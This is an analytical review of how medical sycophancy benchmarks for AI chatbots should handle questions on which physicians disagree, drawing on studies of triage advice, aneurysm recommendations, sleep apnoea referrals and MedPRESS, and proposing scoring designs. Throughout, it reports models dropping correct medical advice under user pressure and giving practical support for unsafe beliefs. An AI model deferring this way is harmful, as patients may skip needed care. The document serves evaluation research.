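A filter based only on the recommendations would keep the aneurysm item in the first two situations and remove it in the last two. In the second situation, it would keep "scans" as the right answer even though every specialist considers treatment reasonable. In the third, it would remove the item even though the whole panel agrees about the state of the evidence. The builder could instead keep that item with "the evidence does not settle this" as the right answer.

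Physicians can agree that a question is open, as they did for the HealthBench conversations tagged as having only irreducible uncertainty. But they may not always agree on which questions are open. The physicians in the ethics study disagreed on more than two-fifths of their answers while rating the questions as only moderately complex. Philipp and colleagues found that physicians agreed less about how difficult a medical question was than about whether an answer to it was correct. A difficult question can have a settled answer, so neither result directly measures agreement about openness. Still, both suggest that a test builder should not let one physician decide which questions are open.

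## Whether models give way more on disputed questions, and where it does most harm

The last of the four claims against the unanimity filter is that models defer most often on the items it removes. This doesn't show that deference does the most harm there. A model might switch between recommending treatment and monitoring for a small aneurysm whenever the patient pushes, with little effect on the patient's prospects. The same model might agree in only one of a hundred conversations that crushing chest pain can wait until Monday, but that one reply could kill someone.

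### When two levels of urgency are both reasonable

The best evidence that models are easier to sway on borderline questions comes from an experiment on ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included test results and examination findings. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as lack of insurance, and whether the patient passed on an opinion such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In each of the 960 replies, ChatGPT Health had to choose among monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

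Half of the vignettes were clear cases, in which only one of these levels was right. The other half were edge cases, in which two neighbouring levels were both reasonable. For example, a patient whose calf swells after a long flight may have a blood clot, and could reasonably go to the emergency department or see a doctor within 48 hours.

On the edge cases, ChatGPT Health departed from its baseline recommendation in 8 of 240 replies (3.3%) when the patient did not pass on an opinion and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) when the patient passed one on. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), whereas the raw counts give only about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it compares replies to the same vignette, and the advice seems to have changed much more readily on some vignettes than on others. The rise of ten percentage points is a better guide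 to how often the advice changed.

Three of the physicians separately assigned each vignette either one level or a range of two, and they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90. The researchers explain in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the division into clear and edge cases emerged from this process. Most edge cases were therefore questions that the physicians agreed were open. A unanimity filter that compared these ratings would have kept most of them, but one that required each physician to name a single level might have removed many.

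The friend's remark seemed to make no difference in the clear cases, but the researchers used a different measure for them. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they counted any change from the baseline in the edge cases, but in the clear cases they counted only advice that was not urgent enough for patients who needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner. Such advice appeared in 20 of 112 replies without a remark (17.9%) and 15 of 112 with one (13.4%).

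Most of these 35 errors came from a single scenario, a worsening asthma attack, which ChatGPT Health failed to treat as an emergency in 28 of 32 replies, so a friend's reassurance could hardly make the advice worse. In the ten vignettes in which the patient needed a doctor within 48 hours, the advice had plenty of room to become less urgent than it should be, but it did so in only two of 160 replies. This is decent evidence that a passing remark rarely stops ChatGPT Health from recommending urgent care when the need is clear. But the count misses other changes, such as when a friend's reassurance lowers the advice from an unnecessary emergency visit to the right level of care. The replies are public, so anyone could recount the clear cases using the rule for the edge cases.

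Even in a like-for-like count, a higher deference rate on borderline questions would not necessarily mean that the model was more sycophantic on them. Suppose a model rates urgency from 0 to 100 and sends everyone above 70 to the emergency department. If a friend's reassurance lowered every rating by five points, a patient rated 73 would no longer be sent, but a patient rated 90 still would. The deference rate would really be higher on borderline questions, and that matters to the patients concerned, but the reassurance would have influenced both ratings equally.

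The remark also came in the patient's first message, before ChatGPT Health had given any advice. The experiment therefore tests whether an opinion influences an answer, whereas a sycophancy test usually checks whether an objection changes an answer already given. Some of the remarks were also false alarms. Of the 40 shifts with and without a remark, 21 were toward less urgent care and 19 toward more urgent care.

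The experiment is smaller than its 960 replies suggest, because the edge cases come from only 15 scenarios. One reviewer in the *Peer Review File* objected that changing the patient's details mostly left the advice unchanged, so the replies were not really 960 separate tests of ChatGPT Health.

### Frightened patients and contested beliefs

Physicians are more likely to disagree about how to manage small aneurysms. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, researchers gave 67 real cases to ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro under four conditions. The first was a clinician's description, and the second retold it in the patient's voice. The third added that the patient was anxious about treatment, and the fourth that the patient was anxious about leaving the aneurysm untreated. They ran each case five times per model and condition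 and kept the majority recommendation.

Overall, patients' fears did not push the models' recommendations toward what the patients seemed to want to hear. In the reported changes for the three models combined, fear of treatment moved five recommendations from treatment to observation and seven the other way. Fear of leaving the aneurysm alone moved four from observation to treatment and three the other way. There were 19 reversals in 402 comparisons, and some of them may be chance, because one run can tip a three-to-two majority.

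In ten cases, Claude recommended treatment to the neutral patient but gave no clear recommendation to the patient who feared treatment. The reverse never happened. It is debatable whether this is deference, because Claude stopped saying that treatment was the better choice but did not say that observation was better. The researchers criticise the behaviour as "algorithmic risk aversion", but an undecided answer may be the most accurate one for a choice this finely balanced.

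Retelling the case in the patient's voice, without adding emotion, had effects of a similar size. Gemini withdrew a recommendation to treat in seven cases and never added one. Some changes that look like deference may therefore be sensitivity to wording.

The researchers also compared the changes with the hospital team's decisions, this time distinguishing between the two ways of closing an aneurysm. Under the two kinds of anxiety, ten changes made a model agree with the team and 18 did not. If both outcomes were equally likely and the changes were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the split is weak evidence that anxiety leads models away from expert advice.

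The main limitation for the fourth claim is that every case concerns an aneurysm. The models kept the same recommendation in 78% to 97% of the paired cases, depending on the model and the comparison, but with no settled cases to compare against, we can't tell whether this is more or less steady than usual. A statement of fear is also milder pressure than an objection, and it can be a legitimate reason to advise a patient differently.

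In *Current Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models Exhibit Sycophantic Behavior in Orthopaedic Contexts*, Perry and colleagues tested two models that are now old, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on openly contested beliefs. According to RYOrtho, an orthopaedics trade publication, the models echoed the user's belief about an ambiguous or controversial statement 56% of the time, contradicted it 32% of the time and expressed uncertainty 12% of the time.

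The 56% figure has no baseline, so it doesn't show how often the models deferred to users. A model that never changed its opinions to please users would still agree with half of them if they took each side equally often. When the two models took a side, they agreed with the user about 64% of the time, but the excess over half could reflect which beliefs the researchers chose.

The same study included exam questions with accepted answers, on which a wrong hint lowered the models' accuracy from 78% to 48%. RYOrtho reports this as a "sycophancy error rate" of 52%, which is the share of all answers that were wrong after a wrong hint. Since the models got 22% wrong without a hint, the hints account for about 30 percentage points. Comparing this with the 56% can't show that models defer more on contested questions, because one figure is a fall in accuracy and the other is simple agreement.

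In a third task, the researchers put false information into the prompt. The models repeated false attributions 99% of the time but corrected distorted statistics 97% of the time. Both kinds of error have a settled answer, so whether a question is settled can't explain the difference, and the kind of fact mattered far more.

### Settled advice under pressure

Joy and Farhan chose only settled topics for *MedPRESS*, yet 86.8% of the conversations contained at least one answer that agreed with the unsafe belief. So these models give way even when the medicine isn't in doubt. A set of disputed questions could score at most 13.2 percentage points higher on this measure. When pressure is this heavy and the models are this easily swayed, leaving out disputed questions can't hide much deference.

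The result depends on which models Joy and Farhan tested. Eighteen of the 20 came from the Gemma, MedGemma, Llama, Phi, Qwen and GPT-OSS families of open models, and many were small. The other two were GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Cost and limited access ruled out other leading commercial models. Gemma-3-4B agreed with the unsafe belief at some point in 99.9% of its conversations, but GPT-5.4-Mini did so in only 50.3%. A model like GPT-5.4-Mini could still give way far more often on disputed questions, and so could the stronger models that were not tested.

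The grading was also strict: the judge, another language model, counted an answer as agreement if it gave practical support for the unsafe belief, even if it included warnings. This seems reasonable for settled topics, where warnings don't cancel the permission that follows them. On a disputed question, the judge could mark down an honest account of both options under the same rule.

In *MedPRESS*, the models agreed with unsafe beliefs most often where the stakes were probably highest. They did so in 55.5% of answers (95% interval 52.8% to 58.4%) in the 200 cases about symptoms that needed medical attention, compared with 45.6% (40.5% to 50.5%) in the cases about demands for medication. Both groups of cases had settled answers, so the models often gave way even when the need for medical attention was clear.

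A study of sleep apnoea found a similar pattern. People with this condition repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep, which can leave them dangerously drowsy during the day. Ratneswaran and colleagues presented the results at the European Respiratory Society's 2026 congress under a title that epocrates, a medical reference service, gives as *Consumer AI chatbots validate patient denial and abandon specialist referral for obstructive sleep apnoea*. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, the researchers invented seven patients who all needed a medical assessment, and wrote two versions of each with the same medical facts. In one version the patient accepted the advice to be assessed, and in the other the patient played down the symptoms and refused tests.

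The researchers held 700 conversations with the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. The chatbots kept recommending an assessment in all 350 conversations with a cooperative patient, but in only 225 of the 350 with a resistant one (64%). In the resistant conversations, they kept the recommendation 22% of the time for a patient whose symptoms suggested severe apnoea and 32% of the time for another who had already fallen asleep while driving.

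If each of the seven patients had the same number of conversations, the chatbots kept the right advice in about 79% of the resistant conversations with the other five. They were therefore much less likely to keep it for the two patients with the clearest danger signs. The study can't show that severe symptoms cause a model to give way, because it has only seven patients and those two may have argued differently from the rest. But it counts against the idea that a strong medical reason is enough to stop a model from changing its advice. The GPT models that complied with every illogical drug request in the Mass General Brigham study also did so when the right answer was medically clear.

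None of these studies applies the same pressure to questions on which physicians agreed and questions on which they split, so nobody can say whether restricting tests to agreed questions raises or lowers a model's deference rate. The ChatGPT Health experiment comes closest, but its borderline cases were not necessarily disputed, and it counted changes in the clear cases differently. There is modest evidence that models change borderline advice more easily, and much stronger evidence that they often abandon settled advice.

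### Whether an unsure model gives way more

Models may defer more on disputed questions because physicians' disagreements probably appear in the books and articles on which models are trained. A model may therefore be less sure of its answer and have less basis for resisting the user's opinion. When a reviewer asked why the friend's remark had affected only the edge cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave a similar explanation. They suggested in the *Peer Review File* that contextual cues can more easily shift a recommendation when two levels are defensible. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it.

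A test would measure how confident a model is in its first answer and then check whether low confidence predicts giving way. One way to measure confidence is to ask the model for a number. ChatGPT Health had to give one with every reply, and its stated confidence averaged 79.3% when its triage advice was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. Even this small gap seems to have come from some vignettes being easier than others, because stated confidence did not predict accuracy among replies to the same vignette. The odds ratio for each ten points of confidence was 0.78, with a 95% interval of 0.39 to 1.54, so the effect could go in either direction.

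These figures measure whether ChatGPT Health's advice was right, not whether it would have stuck to that advice. A confidence score could be a poor guide to errors and still predict which answers a user could overturn. The published replies could be used for a first check, because they include a confidence score for each baseline answer and show which edge cases later shifted. The result would be rough, since there were only 40 shifts from 15 scenarios.

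Another measure of a model's certainty is how often it gives the same answer when nobody challenges it. The chatbots in the sleep apnoea study scored as high as possible on this measure, recommending an assessment in all 350 cooperative conversations, but they dropped the recommendation in 36% of the resistant ones. Consistency is therefore not enough to prevent deference, although chatbots that gave less consistent advice might have given way even more often.

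The aneurysm study could provide a better test because the researchers ran every case five times. They could check whether cases that split three to two in the neutral condition changed more often in the anxiety condition than cases on which all five runs agreed. Their published results use only the majority recommendation, so readers can't make this comparison.

Low confidence might also affect models differently. When the patient feared treatment, Claude gave no clear recommendation in 13 of the 67 aneurysm cases, while ChatGPT did so in one. A model that responds to uncertainty by setting out both options gives the user no firm answer to overturn, so its deference rate on disputed questions could be lower than that of a model that always picks a side.

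### Where giving way does most harm

The total harm from deference depends on how often a question comes up, how often the model gives way, how much worse the new advice is, and how often nobody catches the mistake. Multiplying these gives a rough way to compare disputed questions with settled ones. If a model gives way twice as often on disputed questions, but each change does a tenth as much harm and people catch the mistakes equally often, then disputed questions would have to come up five times as often as settled ones to do the same total harm.

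When a question is in equipoise, a single change of answer should usually do little harm, because the evidence favours neither option. In the ChatGPT Health experiment, 30 of the 32 shifts in advice that followed a friend's remark stayed within the range that physicians considered acceptable. A patient can still be harmed if the model presents its new choice as certain, since that may discourage a proper discussion with a specialist.

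But the HealthBench results suggest that many disputed questions are not in equipoise. If specialists split only because the user didn't give the size of the aneurysm, one option may still be much safer for that patient. A model that accepts the user's preference instead of asking for the size could do serious harm. Accepting the user's preference could also do serious harm when two groups of physicians are each certain that the other is wrong, because one group may be right.

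The clearest examples of serious harm still come from settled questions. A driver with untreated sleep apnoea can kill other people as well as himself, and Mediafax reports that some of the faulty replies did not mention driving. Depending on the chatbot, about a quarter to a half of the resistant conversations ended with lifestyle advice instead of a medical assessment. A point in favour of a unanimity filter is that it would probably keep many questions of this kind, as in the triage study by Delshad and colleagues.

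Models can also make dangerous mistakes without any pressure. ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 replies about clear emergencies, and the friend's remarks did not measurably increase such errors. Teaching ChatGPT Health to resist a friend's opinion would have done little for the patient with asthma, because it usually gave the wrong advice anyway.

The deference rate does not measure how much a bad answer helps someone act on it. Joy and Farhan used keywords in the judge's explanations to estimate what share of the unsafe answers gave practical support, such as helping the user carry out the unsafe plan. The last column below is this share multiplied by each model's rate of unsafe agreement.

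| Model | Answers that agreed with the unsafe belief | Share of those giving practical support | All answers that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 40.8% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.9% | 60.7% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 21.9% | 22.9% | 5.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B agreed with unsafe beliefs about half as often as Gemma-3-4B, but gave practical support for them more often. Classifying explanations by keyword is crude, so the change in the models' ranking matters more than the exact percentages. A model that gives way less often can still do more harm if its bad answers offer more practical help.

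It is harder to establish how often disputed questions come up in real use. A reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study argued that most consumer questions are not emergencies, and that people in real danger are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. The researchers replied in the *Peer Review File* that even rare failures can hurt many people when millions use the service, but they had no data on actual use. Joy and Farhan chose their scenarios using a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, in which people asked about symptoms, treatments, conditions and how to find care. Any of these categories could include both settled and disputed questions.

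The sleep apnoea case suggests that settled questions on which a wrong answer is dangerous needn't be rare. According to Mediafax, the researchers estimate that 80% to 90% of moderate and severe cases go undiagnosed. People with undiagnosed apnoea may not see their condition as an emergency, so they could well ask a chatbot about snoring or tiredness. However, the study followed no real patients and did not show that any chatbot delayed a diagnosis.

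Bad advice is more likely to escape notice when it keeps the patient away from a doctor. If a chatbot recommends closing an aneurysm, a surgical team still has to examine the scans and agree, and it can correct what the patient has read. A person who decides not to have a sleep study may not see anyone who could correct the mistake. The same is true of an aneurysm patient who skips repeat scans because a chatbot was reassuring, so it matters whether the chatbot's answer shifts toward more care or less, as well as what the topic is.

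A clinician's disagreement may not be enough, either. Joe Riley's oncologist had recommended the leukaemia treatment that he refused.

The patient may have trouble spotting the change from the wording of the reply. In the aneurysm study, when patients feared leaving the aneurysm alone, 85% of Gemini's replies opened with empathy and only 4.5% with the recommendation. These replies also had more confident wording and fewer expressions of doubt than its replies to patients who feared treatment. A frightened patient could easily take this as firm advice on a question that specialists consider open. In *MedPRESS*, unsafe answers often gave warnings and then permission anyway, so a user who already wanted to go ahead could read the warnings as a formality.

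Training a model to resist pressure on settled questions could also cause harm on other questions. *MedPRESS* tested an instruction to ignore the user's further comments, opinions and corrections about the medical question. The instruction reduced unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9% of answers, a clear gain when the user has nothing relevant to add. But a user who replies that the aneurysm measures 12 millimetres, or that the headache began an hour ago and is the worst of her life, adds a fact that should change the advice. A test with only settled questions and empty objections would reward the model for ignoring her.

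## Ways to test deference on questions physicians dispute

A patient with a small aneurysm tells a model that she dreads surgery. The model had leaned toward treatment but now recommends repeat scans. A sycophancy test could count this change as deference, but a good surgeon might do the same, because the patient's values should help decide between two medically defensible options.

This is a serious defence of the unanimity filter. A model that switches to recommending antibiotics for a cold has made a mistake, whatever the patient wants. But a model that switches its advice about the aneurysm may be deferring or giving good care, and the switch alone isn't enough to tell which. A test that counted every switch as a fault would penalize models for listening to patients, and training a model to do well on it could make the model worse. The filter avoids this by leaving such questions out.

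But the defence covers only some of the things a user might say. If a patient says "I dread surgery", a model should take that into account when it makes a recommendation, because she knows better than anyone whether it is true. Her saying "Surgery is always safer" gives the model no reason to change its recommendation, since that is a claim about aneurysms and her believing it doesn't make it more likely.

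Even a patient's real preference should change only the model's recommendation. If the model gave a figure for the procedure's stroke risk before she said she was frightened, it should give the same figure afterwards. A model that raises the figure to suit her fear has deferred on a fact, even if its new recommendation is right for her.

| What the user adds | Should the recommendation change? | Should the stated risks change? |
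|---|---|---|
| "I dread surgery" (a preference) | It may | No |
| "Surgery is always safer" (an unsupported claim) | No | No |
| "It has grown since my last scan" (a clinical fact) | It may | Yes |

Real patients mix preferences with unsupported claims. Someone who insists that surgery is always safer probably wants surgery, so a model that moves toward treatment may be responding to her likely preference rather than her claim. A test builder can prevent this by stating the preference in the first message and keeping it constant, for example: "I have no strong feelings about an operation and want whichever option is safer." If the patient then claims that surgery is always safer, her claim adds no information about what she wants. The aneurysm study described earlier varied only patients' fears, which are preferences, so it provides little evidence of how models respond to unsupported claims.

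Test builders can therefore use disputed questions to test deference, provided the user's pressure consists of unsupported claims. They still have to decide what counts as a good answer. There are at least four ways to do this, each with a weakness.

### Repairing the question

When physicians disagree because a question is badly worded or leaves out a fact, the test builder can rewrite it. To find out why they disagree, the builder has to ask each physician for a reason along with the answer. If two of them say they needed to know the size of an aneurysm, the builder can add the size and have the question reviewed again, preferably by physicians who haven't seen the old version.

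*National implementation of multi‐parametric magnetic resonance imaging for prostate cancer detection* describes a British panel on prostate scans that did something similar. Panel members first rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 9, or entered 0 if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Fifteen of them then met, saw how the first ratings were spread, discussed each statement and rated it again. They reworded 39 statements for clarity, removed 23 and added nine. A 0 option would have given the gastroenterologist who seems to have used "comparable" to abstain a clear way to do so. Because the same people discussed the statements before rating them again, any new agreement could have come from the clearer wording or from their colleagues' influence.

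Physicians can also point out faulty questions directly. *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* describes a urology test for which 26 urologists answered every question and then listed the ones they found confusing or irrelevant. The researchers dropped 18 questions and kept 97. They didn't require the urologists to agree on the answers, so questions that divided them could stay in the test.

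Repair can turn a hard question into an easy one. A builder who keeps adding facts until every physician agrees may end up with much the same test as the filter would have produced. Patients also leave out facts in real conversations, and a good model should detect the omission. The builder can therefore keep the original question as a separate item on which the right response is to ask for the size of the aneurysm.

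Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, suggest scoring such an item against an answer key that lists in advance the information a model must ask for. A model that fails to ask for something essential can score at most 2 out of 5 for seeking information, unless it took another clinically acceptable route. A model that asks gets credit even when the patient doesn't know the answer. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters would apply the rubric the same way. In a sycophancy test, the user would demand treatment without mentioning the size, and a model that agreed without asking about it would fail.

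Repair can't help when specialists have all the relevant facts and still disagree.

### Making "the evidence does not settle this" the right answer

If physicians agree that a question is open, the test builder can make "the question is open" the correct answer. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) did this on a small scale. Epstein, a general practitioner in Australia, wrote 142 questions about the country's clinical rules, including those on subsidised medicines, billing and vaccination, and put them to 28 models. On five of the vaccination questions, the guideline gives no directive, so the correct response is to say that the evidence is insufficient.

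A model that hedged on everything would get all five open questions right. Epstein therefore paired each with a settled question on the same topic. A model gets credit for a pair only if it gives no directive on the open question and commits to an answer on the settled one. He scores these pairs separately from the main results.

The models gave a directive in 115 of their 140 answers to the open questions (82.1%), although their instructions told them to abstain when the rules did not let them answer. In the other 25 they correctly gave no directive, and in 23 of those cases they also committed to an answer on the settled question in the pair, so they handled both questions properly in 16.4% of the 140 pairs. The usual fault was false certainty, and very few models hedged on everything.

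These figures don't measure deference, because no user was pressing the models. Epstein ran a separate experiment on ten models in which a user challenged correct answers with a single line. Most models usually kept their answers, but one abandoned 20% of its correct answers. Epstein gives no separate figure for open questions, and the result can't be reproduced from the benchmark's code.

To test deference, the builder would have the user respond to "the evidence does not settle this" by insisting that one option is clearly better. If the model then agreed, the test would count this as deference. But the model may rarely start with the right answer. At the rate Epstein found, it would do so in only about 18% of conversations, so a test that counted only those, as Ping and colleagues did, would discard the rest.

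Someone also has to know that the question is open. Epstein wrote every answer key himself, and the independent review he plans has not happened yet. He first labelled one vaccination question open and later relabelled it settled. Nine models had already given the answer that the new key accepts, which was a fault under the old label.

Answer keys can also go out of date. Epstein used a 2017 review to set ten years as the minimum preventive treatment for a teenager after acute rheumatic fever, but the Australian guideline had changed this to five years in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current figure and were marked wrong. That question was settled, but a new trial could also make an "open" label out of date, so each open item needs a date and regular checks.

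A model could also learn to say only that the evidence is unsettled, which is little help to a patient deciding what to do about her aneurysm. The rubric by Jiang and colleagues suggests a stricter standard. A reply that expresses false certainty gets 1 out of 5, and one that only tells the patient to consult a doctor gets 2. To get the top score, the model must explain where the doubt comes from and, where relevant, what could reduce it. It might explain that the choice depends on the aneurysm's size and position, and on how the patient weighs a possible stroke now against a possible rupture later.

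### Giving credit for more than one answer

The builder could instead list every acceptable answer in advance. For the aneurysm, both "repeat scans" and "treat" would count as right. This avoids marking a sound answer wrong, but a model that switched between the two whenever the user objected would get full marks before and after each switch, so the test couldn't detect its deference.

Medical educators have developed a more refined version, the script concordance test, which gives partial credit for answers that only some experts choose. *Script Concordance Testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a 58-year-old woman who has had bouts of vertigo for two weeks. A student is considering a common inner-ear disorder, then learns that each bout lasts 30 minutes. The student rates how this fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2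 (much more likely), with 0 meaning no effect.

A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same questions separately. The student's credit depends on how many of them chose the same answer:

credit = votes for that answer / votes for the most popular answer

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) gives an example in which 15 of 18 panel members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. A student earns 1 point for −2, 0.13 for −1, 0.07 for 0, and nothing for +1 or +2, which no panel member chooses.

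If three of five specialists would repeat the aneurysm patient's scans and two would treat her, "repeat scans" earns 1 point and "treat" earns 0.67. A model that switches from "repeat scans" to "treat" because the user wants treatment loses a third of a point. If it gives in on antibiotics for the cold, which all five specialists oppose, it loses the whole point. It seems fair that the penalty is smaller when experts are divided. But a model that started with "treat" and gave in to a user who wanted scans would gain a third of a point, even though this user offered no more evidence than the first. The credit depends only on how close the final answer is to the panel's view, regardless of why the model changed its answer.

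The guidance for these tests mostly favours questions that the unanimity filter would remove. Lubarsky and colleagues regard questions with a unanimous panel as "no different from single-correct-answer multiple choice questions". They prefer questions on which the experts' answers vary somewhat around a favourite, and they consider a very wide spread a sign that the question is too ambiguous. According to Fournier and colleagues, questions that divide the panel better distinguish experienced examinees from inexperienced ones. They still recommend including some on which the panel agrees, because these test well-established knowledge. This doesn't show that divided questions measure deference better, because the comparison was between people with different amounts of clinical experience.

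Script concordance tests also need much larger panels than most sycophancy tests have. Lubarsky and colleagues recommend at least 15 members for an important exam, and warn that scores can become unreliable with fewer than ten. With three physicians, a two-to-one split always gives the minority answer half a point, whether nearly half the profession shares that view or almost no one else does.

Developers of these tests have also removed up to a quarter of the questions after checking how well they separated strong examinees from weak ones. Lubarsky and colleagues warn that this can leave parts of the subject uncovered, and advise writing one and a half times as many questions as the final test needs. Test developers who use a unanimity filter could follow the same advice, but would have to write the extra questions on the topics where physicians disagree most.

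In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) concluded that scoring by panel votes "cannot be recommended". They reanalysed one exam and found that someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who used the scale as intended.

Some of the method's proponents checked this on three other exams, which had panels of 16 to 42 people rather than the earlier exam's eight. In Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, a simulated examinee who always answered 0 scored between 52% and 53% on all three. Real examinees averaged 59% on one exam and 68% on the other two, so always answering 0 no longer beat most people. But it did far better than random guessing, and slightly better than the average medical student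 on the radiation oncology exam, who scored 51.6%. On that exam, keeping questions with 0 as the panel's most common answer below 7% of the total would have put the simulated examinee just below the usual pass mark. It would also remove many of the questions that test whether someone can recognise an irrelevant fact.

This is a particular problem for a sycophancy test because an unsupported opinion is irrelevant. If specialists had to rate how "the patient insists that surgery is safer" affects the case for surgery, nearly all of them should choose 0. A model that never changed its answer would get almost full marks on a test made up only of such questions, so the builder has to include conversations in which the user supplies a fact that should change the advice.

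Counting votes can also give credit to mistakes. In *Script concordance test issues*, Perdrix (2026) and two colleagues had 16 experienced physiotherapists answer 21 questions and explain each choice. In 37 of the 336 answers (11%), the explanation didn't seem to fit the answer. That may overstate the problem, since 20 of the 37 explanations were merely incomplete. A statistical check for unusual answers flagged only three of the 37 and missed all six of the clearest cases. Two researchers also independently judged one expert's answers to five questions invalid, even though those answers matched the expert's explanations. A test builder can't tell a defensible minority view from an error by counting votes, so it helps to collect the experts' reasons as well.

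Even without such mistakes, the score measures only agreement with the panel. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, states that its scores reflect agreement with expert opinion and not with an external standard. A panel of cardiologists in the 1980s could have given full credit to an answer recommending encainide, before a trial showed that the drug increased deaths among heart attack patients.

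*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applies the format to language models, using 787 questions built from 194 real emergency cases. A model reads about the patient in stages and rates how each new finding affects several possible diagnoses. Two emergency physicians rated every step separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

The two physicians gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so requiring unanimity would have removed nearly half of the ratings. Mehandru and colleagues kept them, but scored the models against a single answer, with a third physician settling disagreements. They used the question format of a script concordance test without its vote-based scoring, partly because a large panel of emergency specialists would have been too much work. A model therefore gets no separate credit for matching a minority view, although the penalty for being one step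 away from the physicians' answer is only a quarter of the penalty for being at the opposite end of the scale.

### Asking the same question with opposite opinions

Test builders can measure deference most directly, and without an answer key, by presenting the same case several times, varying only the user's opinion, and seeing how much the advice changes.

Suppose a model reads about the aneurysm patient in 100 separate conversations for each version below. The numbers are invented.

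| User's opinion | Conversations in which the model advises treatment |
|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 |
| "Treatment is safer" | 90 of 100 |
| "Treatment is more dangerous" | 25 of 100 |

The spread is the difference between the two versions with opposite opinions:

spread = share advising treatment when the user favours it − share advising treatment when the user opposes it

Here the spread is 90% minus 25%, or 65 percentage points. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a spread near zero, one that always agreed with the user would have a spread of 100 points, and one that tended to contradict the user would have a negative spread. The medical facts are the same in every conversation, so no view about the right treatment can justify the difference. Specialists who disagree about this patient's treatment can still agree that her unsupported opinion shouldn't decide it.

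The model's advice in the version without an opinion limits how often a user's opinion can change it. In that version, the model advised treatment in 60 of 100 conversations, so users who favoured treatment could change its advice in at most 40 and did so in 30, or 75%. Users who opposed treatment could change it in at most 60 and did so in 35, or 58%. Users who opposed treatment therefore changed the advice in more conversations, but in a smaller share of those where it could change.

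Using both opinions also helps to separate deference from other effects of adding a sentence. Suppose another model advises treatment in 60 conversations without an opinion, 50 when the user favours treatment and 40 when the user opposes it. A test with only the opposing user would show a fall of 20 points, which researchers might call deference. But the model also advised treatment less often when the user favoured it, and the spread between the two opinions is only ten points, so much of the fall probably comes from a general shift toward caution. Such a comparison would also have supplied the baseline that the study by Perry and colleagues lacked.

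Each version needs more than one conversation, because a model's advice can vary even when the prompt doesn't. With 100 conversations per version, the 95% margin of error for the 65-point spread is about ten points either way. With five per version, the number of runs in the aneurysm study, it would be more than 40 points. Repeating one case gives a precise result only for that case, so a builder who wants to compare models on disputed questions in general needs many different cases.

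The same design can check whether a model distinguishes claims from preferences. The builder runs one pair of versions with opposite claims about safety, and another with opposite preferences, such as dreading surgery or dreading the wait. If the spread is 65 points for both pairs, the model changes its advice in response to claims as well as preferences. A model with a spread of five points for claims and 50 for preferences responds to what patients want without accepting whatever they believe, and defenders of the filter are right to want to protect that behaviour.

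#### Why a spread of zero is not enough

A rigid model can pass this test and still give bad advice. Suppose a model recommends treating every aneurysm, whatever the user thinks. It advises treatment in all 100 conversations of each version, so its spread is zero. Its spread would also be zero if the patient were a 90-year-old dying of cancer, whose aneurysm every specialist would leave alone.

The builder can catch such a model by adding versions in which the user supplies a relevant clinical fact. The model should move toward treatment if the aneurysm has grown and away from it if the patient has only months to live. The test needs facts that point in both directions, because a model that always recommends treatment can't move further toward it.

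Physicians who disagree about what to recommend may well agree on which way a fact should move the recommendation. If three specialists would repeat the scans and two would treat, all five could still say that growth strengthens the case for treatment. A disputed question can then have a unanimous answer key for how the recommendation should change, though not for the recommendation itself. Script concordance tests use essentially this kind of question. The test builder should still check that the specialists agree, because the emergency physicians in *ER-Reason* often rated the same fact differently.

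The builder also needs settled questions with an ordinary answer key, which would expose the model that always prescribes antibiotics.

#### Comparing disputed questions with settled ones

A test builder does not need an answer key to measure the spread, so the same method works on disputed and settled questions. Comparing the results could test the fourth claim against the filter, that models defer most on the questions it removes.

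The comparison still needs care, because the model's starting rate limits how far a user can move it. Suppose a model advises antibiotics for a cold in 2 of 100 conversations when the user gives no opinion, 20 when the user favours antibiotics and none when the user opposes them. Its spread is 20 points, far below the 65 for the aneurysm, but a user who opposed antibiotics could lower the rate by only 2 points.

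Measured by odds, the user's opinion had more influence on the settled question about antibiotics, even though it changed the advice less often. The odds of advising treatment for the aneurysm rise sixfold, from 60:40 without an opinion to 90:10 when the user favours treatment. The odds of advising antibiotics rise about twelvefold, from 2:98 to 20:80. A builder should report both measures. The difference in percentage points shows how many patients would get different advice, while the change in odds is a better guide to how strongly the opinion affected the model when its starting rates differ.

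### Reporting two scores

A test builder can keep the reliable answer key that the filter provides and still cover disputed questions by reporting one score for the items on which the panel was unanimous and another for the rest. The report would also describe the panel in enough detail for readers to interpret both scores.

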